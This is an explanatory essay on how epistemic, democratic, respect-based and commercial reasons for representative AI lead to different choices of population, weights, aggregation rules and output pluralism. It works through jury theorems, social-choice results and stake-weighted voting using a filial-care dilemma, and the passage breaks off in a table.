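# How epistemic, democratic, respect-based and commercial reasons lead to different designs for representative AI

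## What has to be chosen before an AI can be called representative?

Developers of a representative AI try to make its values, or its default answers, reflect those of a stated population. The idea mostly dates from the era of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A company trains such a model on a large amount of text and then adjusts it, often by paying people to compare its answers and training it to produce answers like the ones they prefer. Both steps can favour some people's views over others'. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a roadmap for models that serve people with differing values, cite studies in which many models skewed towards male, white, American, liberal and wealthy perspectives. One response is cultural alignment, which means adjusting a system so that its answers match the values or norms of particular cultures,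 or testing whether they do. People support this for different reasons, not all of which lead to the same system.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three commercial models whether a user should leave their ageing parents for a career opportunity abroad that would transform the user's future. The user is the eldest child. The parents need regular support, and the younger siblings cannot manage alone. The extended family calls staying a duty, while the parents say they will be fine but are visibly struggling.

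Cultures differ sharply on whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. In China in 2018, 98% of respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study, agreed or agreed strongly that they do (World Values Survey, 2023). In the Netherlands in 2022, 12% agreed and 54% disagreed (World Values Survey, 2024). These percentages come from raw counts that have not been adjusted to produce national estimates, but adjustment is unlikely to close a gap of 86 points.

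So an instruction to "reflect the world's values" does not tell a developer what the assistant should answer. It could mean the view that most human beings hold, or the view of the asker's own country, or some compromise that neither the Chinese nor the Dutch respondents would recognise as theirs. (The survey does not settle the advice even for one country. A person can accept the duty and still think that the eldest should go and send money home.)

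Leaving the matter undecided does not help, because the system will answer anyway. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) took 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums and had GPT-4o name the main value behind each option. They then made three models pick an option in every dilemma. All three models chose options representing benevolence and connection least often, and significantly less often than those representing exploration and growth. The method is rough because it allows only one value per option, relies on a model for the labelling, and forces a bare choice, which real users rarely do. The models are also no longer the newest. Still, the study is decent evidence that a system has a default (what it does when the user gives no instruction on the matter), whether or not anyone set it on purpose.

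### Five choices

Setting that default deliberately requires choosing a population, a unit, weights, an aggregation rule and a form of output.

The population is everyone whose values the system should reflect. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from the people a system will affect, a wider group than its users. In the example, this group includes the ageing parents, who may never have opened the app. Since nobody can ask everyone, developers also have to pick a sample. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing methods used to select citizens' assemblies, or letting the affected people elect representatives. Much of the work they reviewed had instead recruited evaluators through crowdwork sites and contractors such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork.

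The unit is what gets counted: a person, a community, a nation, a moral tradition or a customer. The choice of unit matters most when members of a group disagree. In the World Values Survey's 2018 data for Germany, 48% of respondents accepted the duty to care for parents, 36% rejected it and 15% took neither side. If each nation counts as one unit with one answer, Germany is recorded as supporting the duty and the views of the 36% are lost. Grouping nations into regions can also hide disagreement. *Family policy from a global perspective* (2025) reports strong agreement with the duty across Africa and much of Asia, yet Japan has one of the higher rates of disagreement, despite its Confucian tradition. Smaller units would capture more of this variation, but each would have fewer respondents, so estimates of their views would be less certain.

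Weights set how much each unit's view counts. For China and the Netherlands combined, the same survey answers give three different figures for the share of people who accept the duty. Weighting the two nations equally, which is called parity, gives 55%. Pooling all the respondents gives 62%, because the survey happened to interview more people in China. Weighting by national population gives about 97%, because China has roughly eighty times as many people as the Netherlands.

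Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the research, give the general formula for such a combination, known as a mixture. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

P(y | x) = Σ w(g) · P(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y is one possible answer, and g is a group. P(y | x, g) is the share of that group that gives answer y to question x, and w(g) is the group's weight. The weights of all the groups add up to 1. Multiplying P(y | x, g) by w(g) for each group and adding up the products (Σ) gives P(y | x), the share of the whole population that gives answer y. In Wu and Bodhwani's version, each group's weight is its share of the population, but a designer can use other weights, such as parity or user share (the fraction of a system's users who come from each group).

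The formula works only if every person belongs to exactly one group. Nations roughly meet this condition. A list of "Germans", "Catholics" and "people under thirty" would not, because a young German Catholic would be counted three times and an elderly Dutch atheist not at all.

A match on the total can also hide large errors within groups. Wu and Bodhwani show this with an invented case of two equally weighted groups, in which the answer is "stay near your parents".

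| | Humans who say "stay" | Model's rate of "stay" | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| Total at equal weights | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The model reverses the two groups' views but matches the overall total exactly. A developer who checks only the total would report perfect agreement, while a user from either group who asked for advice reflecting their own community's views would usually get the opposite. The totals also match only because of the weights chosen. If Group 1 had a weight of 0.7 and Group 2 a weight of 0.3, the human total would be 62% and the model's would be 38%. The reversal is harmless if the developer needs only the overall total, but it is a serious failure if the developer thinks each group is entitled to have its views represented accurately.

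### From many views to one result

A mixture describes how opinion divides. Turning it into a result requires an aggregation rule, and reasonable rules can produce different results. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters who rank three options. Here, the options could be three draft answers, A, B and C, to the eldest child.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
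| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C with six, and transfers those votes to the voters' second choices. A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no option beats both of the others. The rule resolves this by disregarding the narrowest majority, A's one-vote margin over B, and B wins. The same rankings therefore produce a different winner under each of the three rules. Other rules use the satisfaction of groups instead of totals. The worst-off-group rule, also called maximin, picks the option that leaves the least satisfied group as satisfied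 as possible.

Developers who train a chatbot on human preferences are using a voting rule, even if they have never thought about voting. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators pick the better of two answers, a second model learns from their picks to score answers, and the chatbot is then trained to produce answers that score highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when annotators disagree, the learned scores rank answers by the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative, which is a form of the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and complete freedom to score each answer separately, so real systems only approximate this ranking. It tends to reward answers that few people strongly object to over answers that a narrow majority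 backs.

Many companies first reduce each comparison to the answer the majority preferred and discard the size of the majority. Halpern and colleagues show that this seemingly minor step replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. Among the 23 voters, each draft wins exactly one contest, so C wins narrowly under Borda but ties with the other two drafts under Copeland.

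### What the user sees

The last choice is the form of the output. A system can give everyone the winning answer or use one of three alternatives that Sorensen and colleagues define as kinds of pluralism.

Under Overton pluralism, the system presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The eldest child would read the case for going, the case for staying and perhaps some arrangements in between. Somebody has to decide which views fall inside the window, and a poor choice can create false balance by presenting a fringe view as equal to a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support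 each view has, though they add that models of the time did this poorly.

Steerable pluralism means that the system faithfully adopts a perspective on request. A user can ask for advice from a Confucian point of view, or a secular Dutch one, and get it. Designers must still choose a default, because many people will ask a question without naming a perspective. If the system guesses one from the user's country, it risks stereotyping. A Japanese user might receive advice stressing filial duty that many Japanese people would reject.

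Distributional pluralism requires a system to give each answer as often as the reference population gives it. If a system gave advice in proportion to the German survey figures, about 48 out of a hundred Germans with the same dilemma would be told that they have a duty to their parents and 36 that they do not, and chance would decide who was told which. This seems a poor way to give advice, but Sorensen and colleagues mainly have other uses in mind, such as simulating a population or testing a survey before running it. They concede that such randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. They also ask who the target population of a general system like ChatGPT would be, but do not answer.

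Wu and Bodhwani's classification separates what a model should do with disagreement from whose preferences define success. Calling a model "distributionally pluralistic" is therefore incomplete without saying whose preferences count. The two choices are independent, since a system can be steerable towards nations or age groups, and can show the range of views in one country or in many.

### Four reasons to want it

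Technical skill is not enough to make these choices. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a proposal for keeping models in step with the populations they serve, warns that choosing the jury, the questions and the voting rule involves normative decisions, and that an unrepresentative result could look democratically legitimate. Choosing well requires knowing why the AI should be representative, and there are at least four possible reasons.

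The epistemic reason for consulting many cultures is that it makes the answers more likely to be right. Conitzer and colleagues argue that input from diverse people makes it less likely that something important is missed, although the research they cite concerns votes on questions of fact.

The democratic reason is that people subject to a power should share control of it as equals. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) comes close to this when it describes alignment as a governance problem that calls for legitimate input from the affected populations, but the word "legitimate" doesn't specify how large each person's share of control should be.

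The respect-based reason for including cultures, or people as members of them, is that leaving them out treats them as inferior. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026) lean towards this reason in *AlignCultura*. They worry about stereotyped and insensitive answers, and they base their test on UNESCO's principles of cultural diversity.

The commercial reason is that fitting a system to its users' values wins and keeps customers. Sorensen and colleagues argue that a model stuck with one set of values is of little use to people who do not share them. Their argument is not about revenue, but a company could use it to make the commercial case.

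Advocates often offer several of these reasons together. Conitzer and colleagues list fairness, accuracy and broader buy-in on a single page, and "buy-in" could be a democratic aim or a commercial one. We can separate the reasons by asking which design choices each would prescribe. A reason prescribes a choice if, supposing it were the true reason, that choice would serve it better than the alternatives. Weighting people by user share serves the commercial reason, since people who will never be customers bring in no money. It fails the democratic reason, because the ageing parents may have to live with the consequences of the advice while their views count for nothing. The test takes each reason as given and identifies the population, unit, weights, rule and output that a person who sincerely held it would have to pick. It does not assess whether companies ought to care about revenue or whether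 anyone can owe respect to a culture.

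## Which design follows if cultures are consulted to find the right answer?

People who consult many cultures for the sake of accuracy must assume that a moral question can have better and worse answers, whatever anyone thinks of them. Advising the eldest child to leave, for example, could be a mistake even if most people approved of it. Some philosophers deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) replies that the assumption does not require moral facts that hold for every society. A standard that a society constructed for itself would be enough, provided it existed before anyone voted. That reply is of limited use for a worldwide assistant, because a Chinese standard and a Dutch one could make opposite advice correct. There would then be no reason to ask the Dutch about a Chinese family. Consulting both groups makes sense only if they are at least partly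 answering the same question.

### What a majority is worth

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, showed how a crowd can be more reliable than its members. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Every judge has the same probability p of picking the correct option, and p is above one half. The judgments are also independent, which means that one judge's being right makes it neither more nor less likely that another is right. Under these assumptions, adding judges (and keeping their number odd, to avoid ties) makes a correct majority more likely, and its probability approaches 1. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the formula for n judges:

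P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, h) · p^h · (1 − p)^(n − h), summed over every h from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here h is the number of judges who are right, and C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick h judges out of n. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of three judges is right 65% of the time, a majority of eleven 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

The theorem also implies that when judges are more often wrong than right, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. If each of the 101 judges is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. This is a danger in ethics. For many centuries most large societies accepted slavery in some form, and polling more of them would only have increased confidence in the wrong answer.

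Judges also differ in ability. Nitzan and Paroush proved in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) that the most accurate rule for independent judges is a weighted majority, in which a judge who is right with probability p has the weight

w = log(p / (1 − p))

The logarithm is used because evidence combines by multiplying odds. Suppose that "leave" and "stay" start out equally likely to be correct. A judge who is right 70% of the time and favours leaving moves the odds to 7 to 3 for leaving. Each judge who is right 60% of the time and favours staying then multiplies those odds by 2/3. After two such judges the odds are 28 to 27, so leaving is still slightly more likely to be correct. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the judgements can be added up as weighted votes. With natural logarithms, the 70% judge has a weight of 0.85 and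 each 60% judge has a weight of 0.41, about half as much.

Shapley and Grofman give an example with five judges, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than one of the best judges alone. The weighted majority does best, at 92.7%, because the two strong judges decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they disagree. In this example, adding the weaker judges improves on the best judge only if their votes count for less.

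A judge who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight, so the designer should treat that judge's verdict as a reason for the opposite answer. Accuracy requires this rule, though nobody who thinks people are entitled to a vote would accept it.

### How many judges is a tradition?

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a secret ballot does not guarantee it, because voters who never influence each other can still share evidence, a language and a set of concepts. These common causes usually make people right or wrong together, and they limit how much adding voters can improve accuracy. Suppose that a tradition's shared sources lead most adherents to the right answer on seven moral questions in ten and mislead most of them on the other three. A majority vote among a billion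 adherents will then still get about three questions in ten wrong.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated how much such dependence costs. They compared a set of dependent sources with the smaller number of independent ones that would be equally precise. The simplest case is an average of ratings. Suppose that n judges each rate the strength of the duty to ageing parents on a ten-point scale, and that each rating contains an error with variance σ². If the errors are independent, their average has variance σ²/n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number of judgments, meaning how many independent judgments the correlated ones are worth, is therefore:

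n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, this number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Judges consulted | Effective number at r = 0.05 | At r = 0.2 | At r = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 5 | 1.7 |

A correlation of 0.6 is not extreme. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, researchers have found that average correlation among managers' sales forecasts. At the milder value of 0.2, Condorcet's 101 judges are worth about five. A majority of five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time is correct about 68% of the time, a long way below 98%. (The formula describes averages, so for majority votes this is only an approximation.)

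As a practical remedy, Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting voters into blocs so that judgments correlate within a bloc but not between blocs. The designer finds the best rule inside each bloc, estimates how reliable the bloc is under that rule, and then weights it as a single judge. Applied to cultures, this method treats each independent moral tradition as one judge. Two nations whose errors correlate at 0.9 because they share a tradition have an effective number of 1.05, so together they should count for barely more than one nation with unrelated sources.

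If cultures are consulted to find the right answer, population size matters very little. Weighting by population gave the Chinese view of filial duty about eighty times the influence of the Dutch one. If each country represented one tradition, and the two traditions were equally reliable, a designer who wanted accuracy would weight them equally. Interviewing another ten thousand people in China would show more precisely what the Chinese view is, but would add very little evidence that it is correct. However, each country contains several traditions, and a tradition can cross borders without producing the same answers everywhere, as Japan's dissent on filial duty shows. The designer would therefore have to map traditions directly instead of treating each country as having only one.

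That map is hard to draw because r measures the correlation between traditions' errors, not their verdicts, and two reliable traditions will often agree because both are right. The better clue is whether one people converted or ruled the other, or whether both learned from the same texts. Agreement between traditions that had little contact is stronger evidence than agreement between neighbours who share a scripture.

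The aim of finding the right answer also changes whom to consult. Conitzer and colleagues start from the people a system will affect, but being affected by advice does not make anyone a better judge of it. A designer seeking accuracy would even have reason to include a tradition with no living followers, such as ancient Stoicism, if its texts contained insights found nowhere else.

### One voice or proportional numbers?

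A tradition can contribute votes, but it can also supply an argument that nobody else had thought of, and hearing that argument twice adds little. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge (1999) draws a related distinction for legislatures between deliberation, which aims at understanding which policies are good, and aggregation, which aims at a legitimate decision when interests conflict. Deliberation needs at least one person who can speak for each group that has relevant information or perspectives. Left-handers, for example, should have a voice in deliberation about the design of surgical instruments, however few they are. Aggregation needs each group's interests to carry weight in proportion to its numbers.

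The epistemic reason favors deliberation, but one good spokesperson per tradition may not be enough for it. Mansbridge gives four practical reasons why disadvantaged groups often need representatives in proportion to their numbers, even when the only aim is to deliberate well. First, more members can develop ideas together, particularly ideas that go against the prevailing wisdom. Second, members may need a critical mass before they are willing to voice a minority position, and before others believe that many people hold it. Third, a group needs enough members to take part in every committee that settles important details. The fourth reason, which she considers the most important, is that every group disagrees internally, and a few people cannot easily convey the full range of its views.

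Not all of these reasons apply to an AI company's consultation. If contributors write their judgments alone and anonymously, nobody needs a critical mass to speak up. The company needs committee members only if it splits the work among several panels. Internal disagreement matters in every format, because consulting only one Confucian or one Catholic would hide the disagreements within each tradition. None of these reasons requires seats in proportion to world population. A tradition with a hundred times as many followers as another does not have a hundred times as many internal positions, so its number of seats should depend on the variety of its views.

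Mansbridge also argues that choosing representatives should to some extent screen out views that are useless or harmful to the whole society. A developer who wants accuracy can accept this more easily than one who thinks every view has a claim to be counted. But the developer would have to judge which views are harmful before holding the consultation meant to find that out. If it removed every tradition that offended its own staff, the consultation would mostly repeat the staff's opinions. It would be safer to screen individual claims for factual error, and to hear the argument for an offensive conclusion before discounting the conclusion.

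When participants deliberate, they share their sources, which usually makes each of them better informed but makes their later votes less independent. A designer would therefore record everyone's judgment both before and after the discussion. If participants from all the traditions agree only after one eloquent speaker has persuaded them, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right than if they had reached it independently.

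Supporters of diversity often cite a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004 in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their model, a problem has a finite set of possible solutions, one of which is best. One member of a group improves a solution until stuck, then another takes over from there, and the group stops when no member can improve it further. Hong and Page assume that no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point, that every solution except the best can be improved by someone in the pool of solvers, and that one solver is better on average than all the rest. They prove that, if the pool and the groups are large enough, a group drawn at random will outperform a group of the best individual performers.

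The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem follows almost immediately from its assumptions. The model allows many copies of the same type of solver, so in a large enough crowd the top performers are all copies of the single best solver and get stuck in the same places. The random group is large enough to include someone who can help wherever the others get stuck. The theorem therefore compares one solver, copied many times, with a group whose success the assumptions guarantee. It does not show that a diverse group of ordinary people will outperform a realistic group of experts, who differ from each other.

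The criticism is convincing, and moral questions raise a further problem. Hong and Page's solvers all agree on which of two solutions is better, but cultures disagree about this in the eldest child's dilemma, so what one adviser considers an improvement may seem worse to another. The argument still supports a more modest claim, that advisers from different cultures can suggest options others would miss. An adviser used to large households might suggest that cousins share the care. Someone from a culture of small families might never consider this, but both could recognise it as better than leaving the parents alone.

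### Measuring competence without an answer key

To calculate the optimal weights, a designer must know how often each tradition is right, and nobody does. Berend and Sapir, in *Range of Asymptotic Behaviour of the Optimality Probability*, call full knowledge of the judges' competence a very restrictive assumption, even for ordinary committees. Shapley and Grofman offer three ways around the problem. A designer can use a track record, as with people who predict the price of gold, but there is no published record of correct moral answers to check against. The judges can rate each other and the designer can combine their ratings, but members of a large tradition may rate each other highly. Or the designer can define the correct answer as the one that a majority of an unlimited population would choose, but then a consultation can be accurate only about public opinion, which abandons the original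 aim of finding the right answer.

Anthropologists have a more sophisticated method, cultural consensus theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced in 1986. It estimates both the answers and each respondent's competence from the pattern of agreement alone. It assumes that people answer independently and share a body of knowledge, so those who know more of it will agree with each other more often. The researcher calculates how strongly each pair of respondents' answers correlate across a set of questions, then uses a standard technique to find the single pattern, known as the first factor, that explains as much of this agreement as possible. A respondent's competence is the strength of their link to that factor, and the consensus answer is the average of all the answers, weighted by competence.

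Suppose that Ana's and Ben's answers correlate at 0.8, while Chidi's correlate with each of theirs at 0.2. Ana and Ben then receive equal competence scores, and Chidi scores about 45% as much as either of them. Those scores would be sensible if Ana and Ben had independently learned the same facts. But if they agree because they attended the same school and absorbed the same mistakes, the correlations are between their errors, and the most precise average would give Chidi about 1.75 times as much weight as Ana or Ben. The answers alone do not show which explanation is true, and therefore which weights to use.

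Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used the theory to compare language models with people. They took World Values Survey answers from ten countries, covering 146 questions in 12 domains, and asked ten models to answer as someone from each country would, using six versions of the prompt for each model. When they scored people and models together, people had the highest competence in several domains, including social values and happiness, while some models outscored people in others.

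They also estimated one consensus from the people alone and another from the models alone, and checked how often the two matched after rounding. On religious values, the two matched on every question in the five more ethnically mixed countries and on 80% in the other five. On ethical values and norms, the domain closest to moral advice, they matched on only 34% in the more mixed countries and 50% in the others. Exact matches are less likely on longer answer scales, so comparisons between domains are less reliable. The models, which include GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, are also no longer recent.

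A single shared pattern explained more of the variation among the models than among the people in ten of the 12 domains in the mixed countries, and in eight of the 12 in the other countries. Ethical values were an exception in both groups of countries. A developer who replaced human respondents with simulated ones would therefore usually consult a more uniform crowd, which bears directly on the independence of the answers.

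Pothugunta and Lalor warn that a high competence score means closeness to the majority's pattern of answers and does not show better cultural knowledge. It shows even less about moral knowledge, because the method can identify what each culture believes but not which culture is right. On the question of whether people have a duty to care for their parents, accepting the duty would bring a person closer to the consensus in China, where 98% of respondents accepted it, but further from the consensus in the Netherlands, where 12% did.

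Pooling the two populations would not help. Suppose a sample contains 60 people from one tradition and 40 from another, with equal correlations inside each tradition and none between them. Only the 60 would load on the first factor, so the other 40 would all get a competence score of zero. The second factor would be roughly two-thirds as strong as the first, which would warn an analyst that the two groups share no consensus. If the analyst ignored that warning, the larger group would decide the answer because of its size, even though the method is meant to weight people by competence.

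A designer can still measure part of what matters, because advice to the eldest child depends partly on facts, such as how parents fare when a child leaves and sends money home. Contributors can predict these facts, and researchers can check the predictions. For the purely moral part, it is reasonable to start by giving traditions, rather than nations, equal weight if there is no evidence that one tradition is more reliable than another. Good evidence that a tradition's moral judgments are unreliable would be a reason to lower its weight.

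### Would experts do better?

If accuracy is all that matters, a company might do better to hire a few moral philosophers than to consult the world's cultures. Shapley and Grofman describe a case in which three judges are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, and the best rule is to follow the third and ignore the others. But if the weakest judge improves to 65%, the best rule is a simple majority vote. Whether to defer to experts therefore depends on fairly small differences in competence, which nobody can measure in ethics.

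Experts also tend to share their training. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* notes that they often agree so closely that consulting more of them adds almost nothing. Ten philosophers who studied the same authors in similar departments may be only as informative as two independent ones. As an invented example, suppose that one expert is right 70% of the time and that seven independent traditions are each right 60% of the time. A majority of the traditions is right 71% of the time, about as often as the expert. Combining all eight under the optimal weights raises this to 76%, so the rule does not force a choice between expertise and breadth.

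According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher David Estlund rejects rule by the competent because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, and those they exclude could rightly object. When the aim is accuracy, doubt about who is competent is still a reason to spread the weight more evenly, but the objection from those excluded is about legitimacy and doesn't apply. If someone found a reliable test of moral judgment, the epistemic reason would support giving its top scorers most of the power, whichever cultures they came from. Until then, experts are most useful for checking facts, finding flaws in arguments and tracing which traditions borrowed from which.

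To serve accuracy, the system should also give the user the best-supported answer and say how strong the support is. Distributional pluralism would lose most of the benefit of consulting many judges. A system that picked one of Condorcet's 101 verdicts at random would be right 60% of the time, while the majority's answer is right 98% of the time. If nine independent traditions are each right 60% of the time and split five to four, the leading answer has only a 60% chance of being correct, so the eldest child should hear the main considerations on both sides and at most a mild recommendation. If the traditions split eight to one, the chance is about 94%, and the system should give a clear answer, even to a user from the one tradition that disagreed.

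## Which design follows if everyone should have an equal say?

Under the democratic reason, people get a say because a system has power over them, whether or not they are good judges of moral questions. A billion people who learned the same answer from the same book may add little more than one judge if the aim is accuracy, but each of them counts in full if the aim is shared control, because the system can affect each of their lives. Votes therefore belong to individual people. Nations and traditions matter only as ways of organising people, so a tradition with no living followers gets no votes.

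The natural starting point is to give everyone equal weight. John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes because he thought they understood the issues better and were more impartial. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, reject his proposal because knowing more does not give anyone a right to represent other people's interests. Experts may still persuade voters with good arguments, but the voters decide for themselves.

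### Why majority rule?

Suppose voters must choose between two defaults for family advice, one that leans towards staying near ageing parents and one that leans towards leaving. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, May (1952) proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets three conditions. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019) restate them in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*. Anonymity means that the result stays the same if voters swap ballots. Neutrality means that neither option has a built-in advantage. Positive responsiveness means that if an option is tied or winning and one more voter switches to it, it wins outright.

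Each condition rules out something a company might want to do. Giving paying customers two votes would violate anonymity. Keeping the current default unless two-thirds of voters wanted to change it would violate neutrality. Declaring a tie whenever the margin was two votes or fewer would violate positive responsiveness, because one person switching sides could not break an even split. Anonymity already assumes that people should have equal votes, so the theorem does not prove it.

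With three or more options, many rules meet May's conditions, including the Borda count, which standard preference training approximates. Horan and colleagues cite a pattern of seven voters that exposes a weakness in Borda and similar rules. Here it is with three possible pieces of advice for the eldest child:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Stay | Go and send money | Go |
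| 2 | Go and send money | Go | Stay |
| 1 | Go and send money | Stay | Go |
| 1 | Go | Stay | Go and send money |

"Go and send money" wins with 9 points, against 8 for "stay" and 4 for "go". If the organiser removes "go", which came last, "stay" wins by four votes to three. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore change the result without changing any ballots.

Horan and colleagues show that this problem disappears if we add the condition that deleting a losing option must not change the result. When voters rank the options without ties and one option beats every other head to head, the only rule that meets all the conditions is to choose that option. The 23 voters in the earlier example had no such option because their majorities formed a cycle. No rule meets all the conditions across a range of cases only slightly wider than those with a clear winner. Dasgupta and Maskin defend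 majority rule differently in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, by proving that it satisfies five standard requirements over a wider class of preferences than essentially any other rule. A designer who wants equal control would therefore compare options in pairs, agree in advance on how to break cycles, and let voters propose their own options.

### Who gets a vote?

A company can reach its own users most easily. But if only users vote, the ageing parents have no say over the advice their child receives.

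They do have a say under the all-affected principle. Angell and Huseby (2020) define it in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* as the view that a person should have a say on a decision if and only if it affects their interests. The younger siblings would also have a say, because they might have to take over the care. Fung and Gray (2024) think many people find the principle attractive because it is so simple (*The All-Affected Principle*).

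The principle is harder to apply. Angell and Huseby point out that its supporters still have to specify whether a decision must actually affect people to give them a say, or whether a probable or possible effect is enough. They must also specify whether every interest counts or only important ones. On the loosest reading, nearly everyone alive could claim a vote on the defaults of an assistant used worldwide. Some affected people, such as a parent with severe dementia, also cannot vote for themselves. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give that parent's share of power to whoever is most likely to represent the parent's interests correctly. In this case, that person is probably not the eldest child, who has a career at stake.

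The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote to everyone bound by a set of rules. Philosophers developed it for laws. Applied to AI, it would include a user whose request the system refuses and a person whose benefit claim an AI system decides, even if that person never used the system. It would probably exclude the parents, because the assistant places them under no rule. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, argue that even the best version of this principle has serious difficulties. They suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle, which would include the parents.

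### Does it matter if users can leave?

A chatbot has no police, so it is fair to ask whether it subjects anyone to anything. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss a personal assistant that refuses to buy meat because of its moral rules. The assistant does not order anybody to stop eating meat. If there is a problem, it is coercion, which here means restricting people's freedom to act as they wish, and the coercer is whoever chose the rules. Steingrüber and Baum argue that anyone who wants to use this worry to justify democratic control, instead of control by moral experts, must establish four claims:

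1. It is possible to coerce people through an AI's rules.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure can supply the missing justification.
4. Experts cannot prevent the unjustified coercion by other means.

The case for a vote is weaker in two ways if users can easily switch to another AI. First, if an assistant refuses to buy meat but users can buy it through a different assistant or at a shop, the refusal coerces them no more than a vegan supermarket does. It could coerce them if the assistant had become the standard way to shop, by law or in practice, and was very hard to avoid. Second, experts could prevent coercion without a vote by making sure that several AIs with different values were always available for each purpose.

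They might even justify some coercion. One proposal for acting under moral uncertainty gives each moral theory a weight and chooses the option with the best weighted score. If that method is sound, justification could come from something other than a vote.

A vote also needs justifying, because some of the people affected may reasonably reject its rules, such as giving everyone an equal vote. Steingrüber and Baum add that if a procedure yields only what everyone can accept, the result may include too little to regulate an AI. Majority voting settles more, but only by overruling people, which is what the procedure was supposed to justify. They present these as problems for democrats to solve and do not claim to have refuted the democratic position.

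The argument about switching is convincing when a system refuses a request and a real alternative exists. But another assistant with the same values is not much of an alternative. The three models in *Growth First, Care Second?* all leaned the same way, so switching between them would have changed little. Switching also doesn't help the parents, who cannot choose which assistant their child consults.

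Advice about moving abroad hardly coerces the child, who can ignore it, and it doesn't coerce the parents, whose claim to a vote comes from being affected. The coercion argument is therefore strongest for systems that control access to something people need, such as shopping, work or public services, and weak for a chatbot that only advises. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that leaving can be a legitimate way to exert pressure, as when consumers change suppliers, but they note that speaking up conveys more information. A company that loses a customer may never learn which default made them leave.

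### Should people with more at stake get more votes?

Advice to the eldest child could change the parents' daily lives and make almost no difference to a neighbour's. Brighouse and Fleurbaey therefore replace equal power with power in proportion to stakes. A person's stake is how much the choice affects their interests, which include everything that helps a life go well, not only money. Feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to earn extra votes. When stakes are roughly equal, as they think is the case in national elections, the principle gives everyone an equal vote. They argue that equal votes are disrespectful when stakes are very unequal, because people with a lot to lose must submit to others who are barely affected.

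They support this with a theorem. Let I(x) be how well a person's life goes under option x, and let f be a function that converts this level into a score. In a choice between options x and y, each person's vote has the weight

weight = |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

If everyone votes for the option that serves their interests better, the winner is the option with the higher total score. Each person's vote is weighted by the size of their gain or loss in score, so when the winning side has more total weight, its gains must exceed the other side's losses. The function f can also give priority to the worst-off by making the same improvement add more to the score of someone who is badly off.

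Suppose three people vote on what the assistant should recommend: a parent, the eldest child, and the child's partner, who would also move. The wellbeing figures are invented.

| Voter | Wellbeing if the child stays | Wellbeing if the child leaves | Vote | Weight without priority | Weight with f as the square root |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent | 36 | 9 | Stay | 27 | 3 |
| Eldest child | 64 | 81 | Leave | 17 | 1 |
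| Partner | 64 | 81 | Leave | 17 | 1 |

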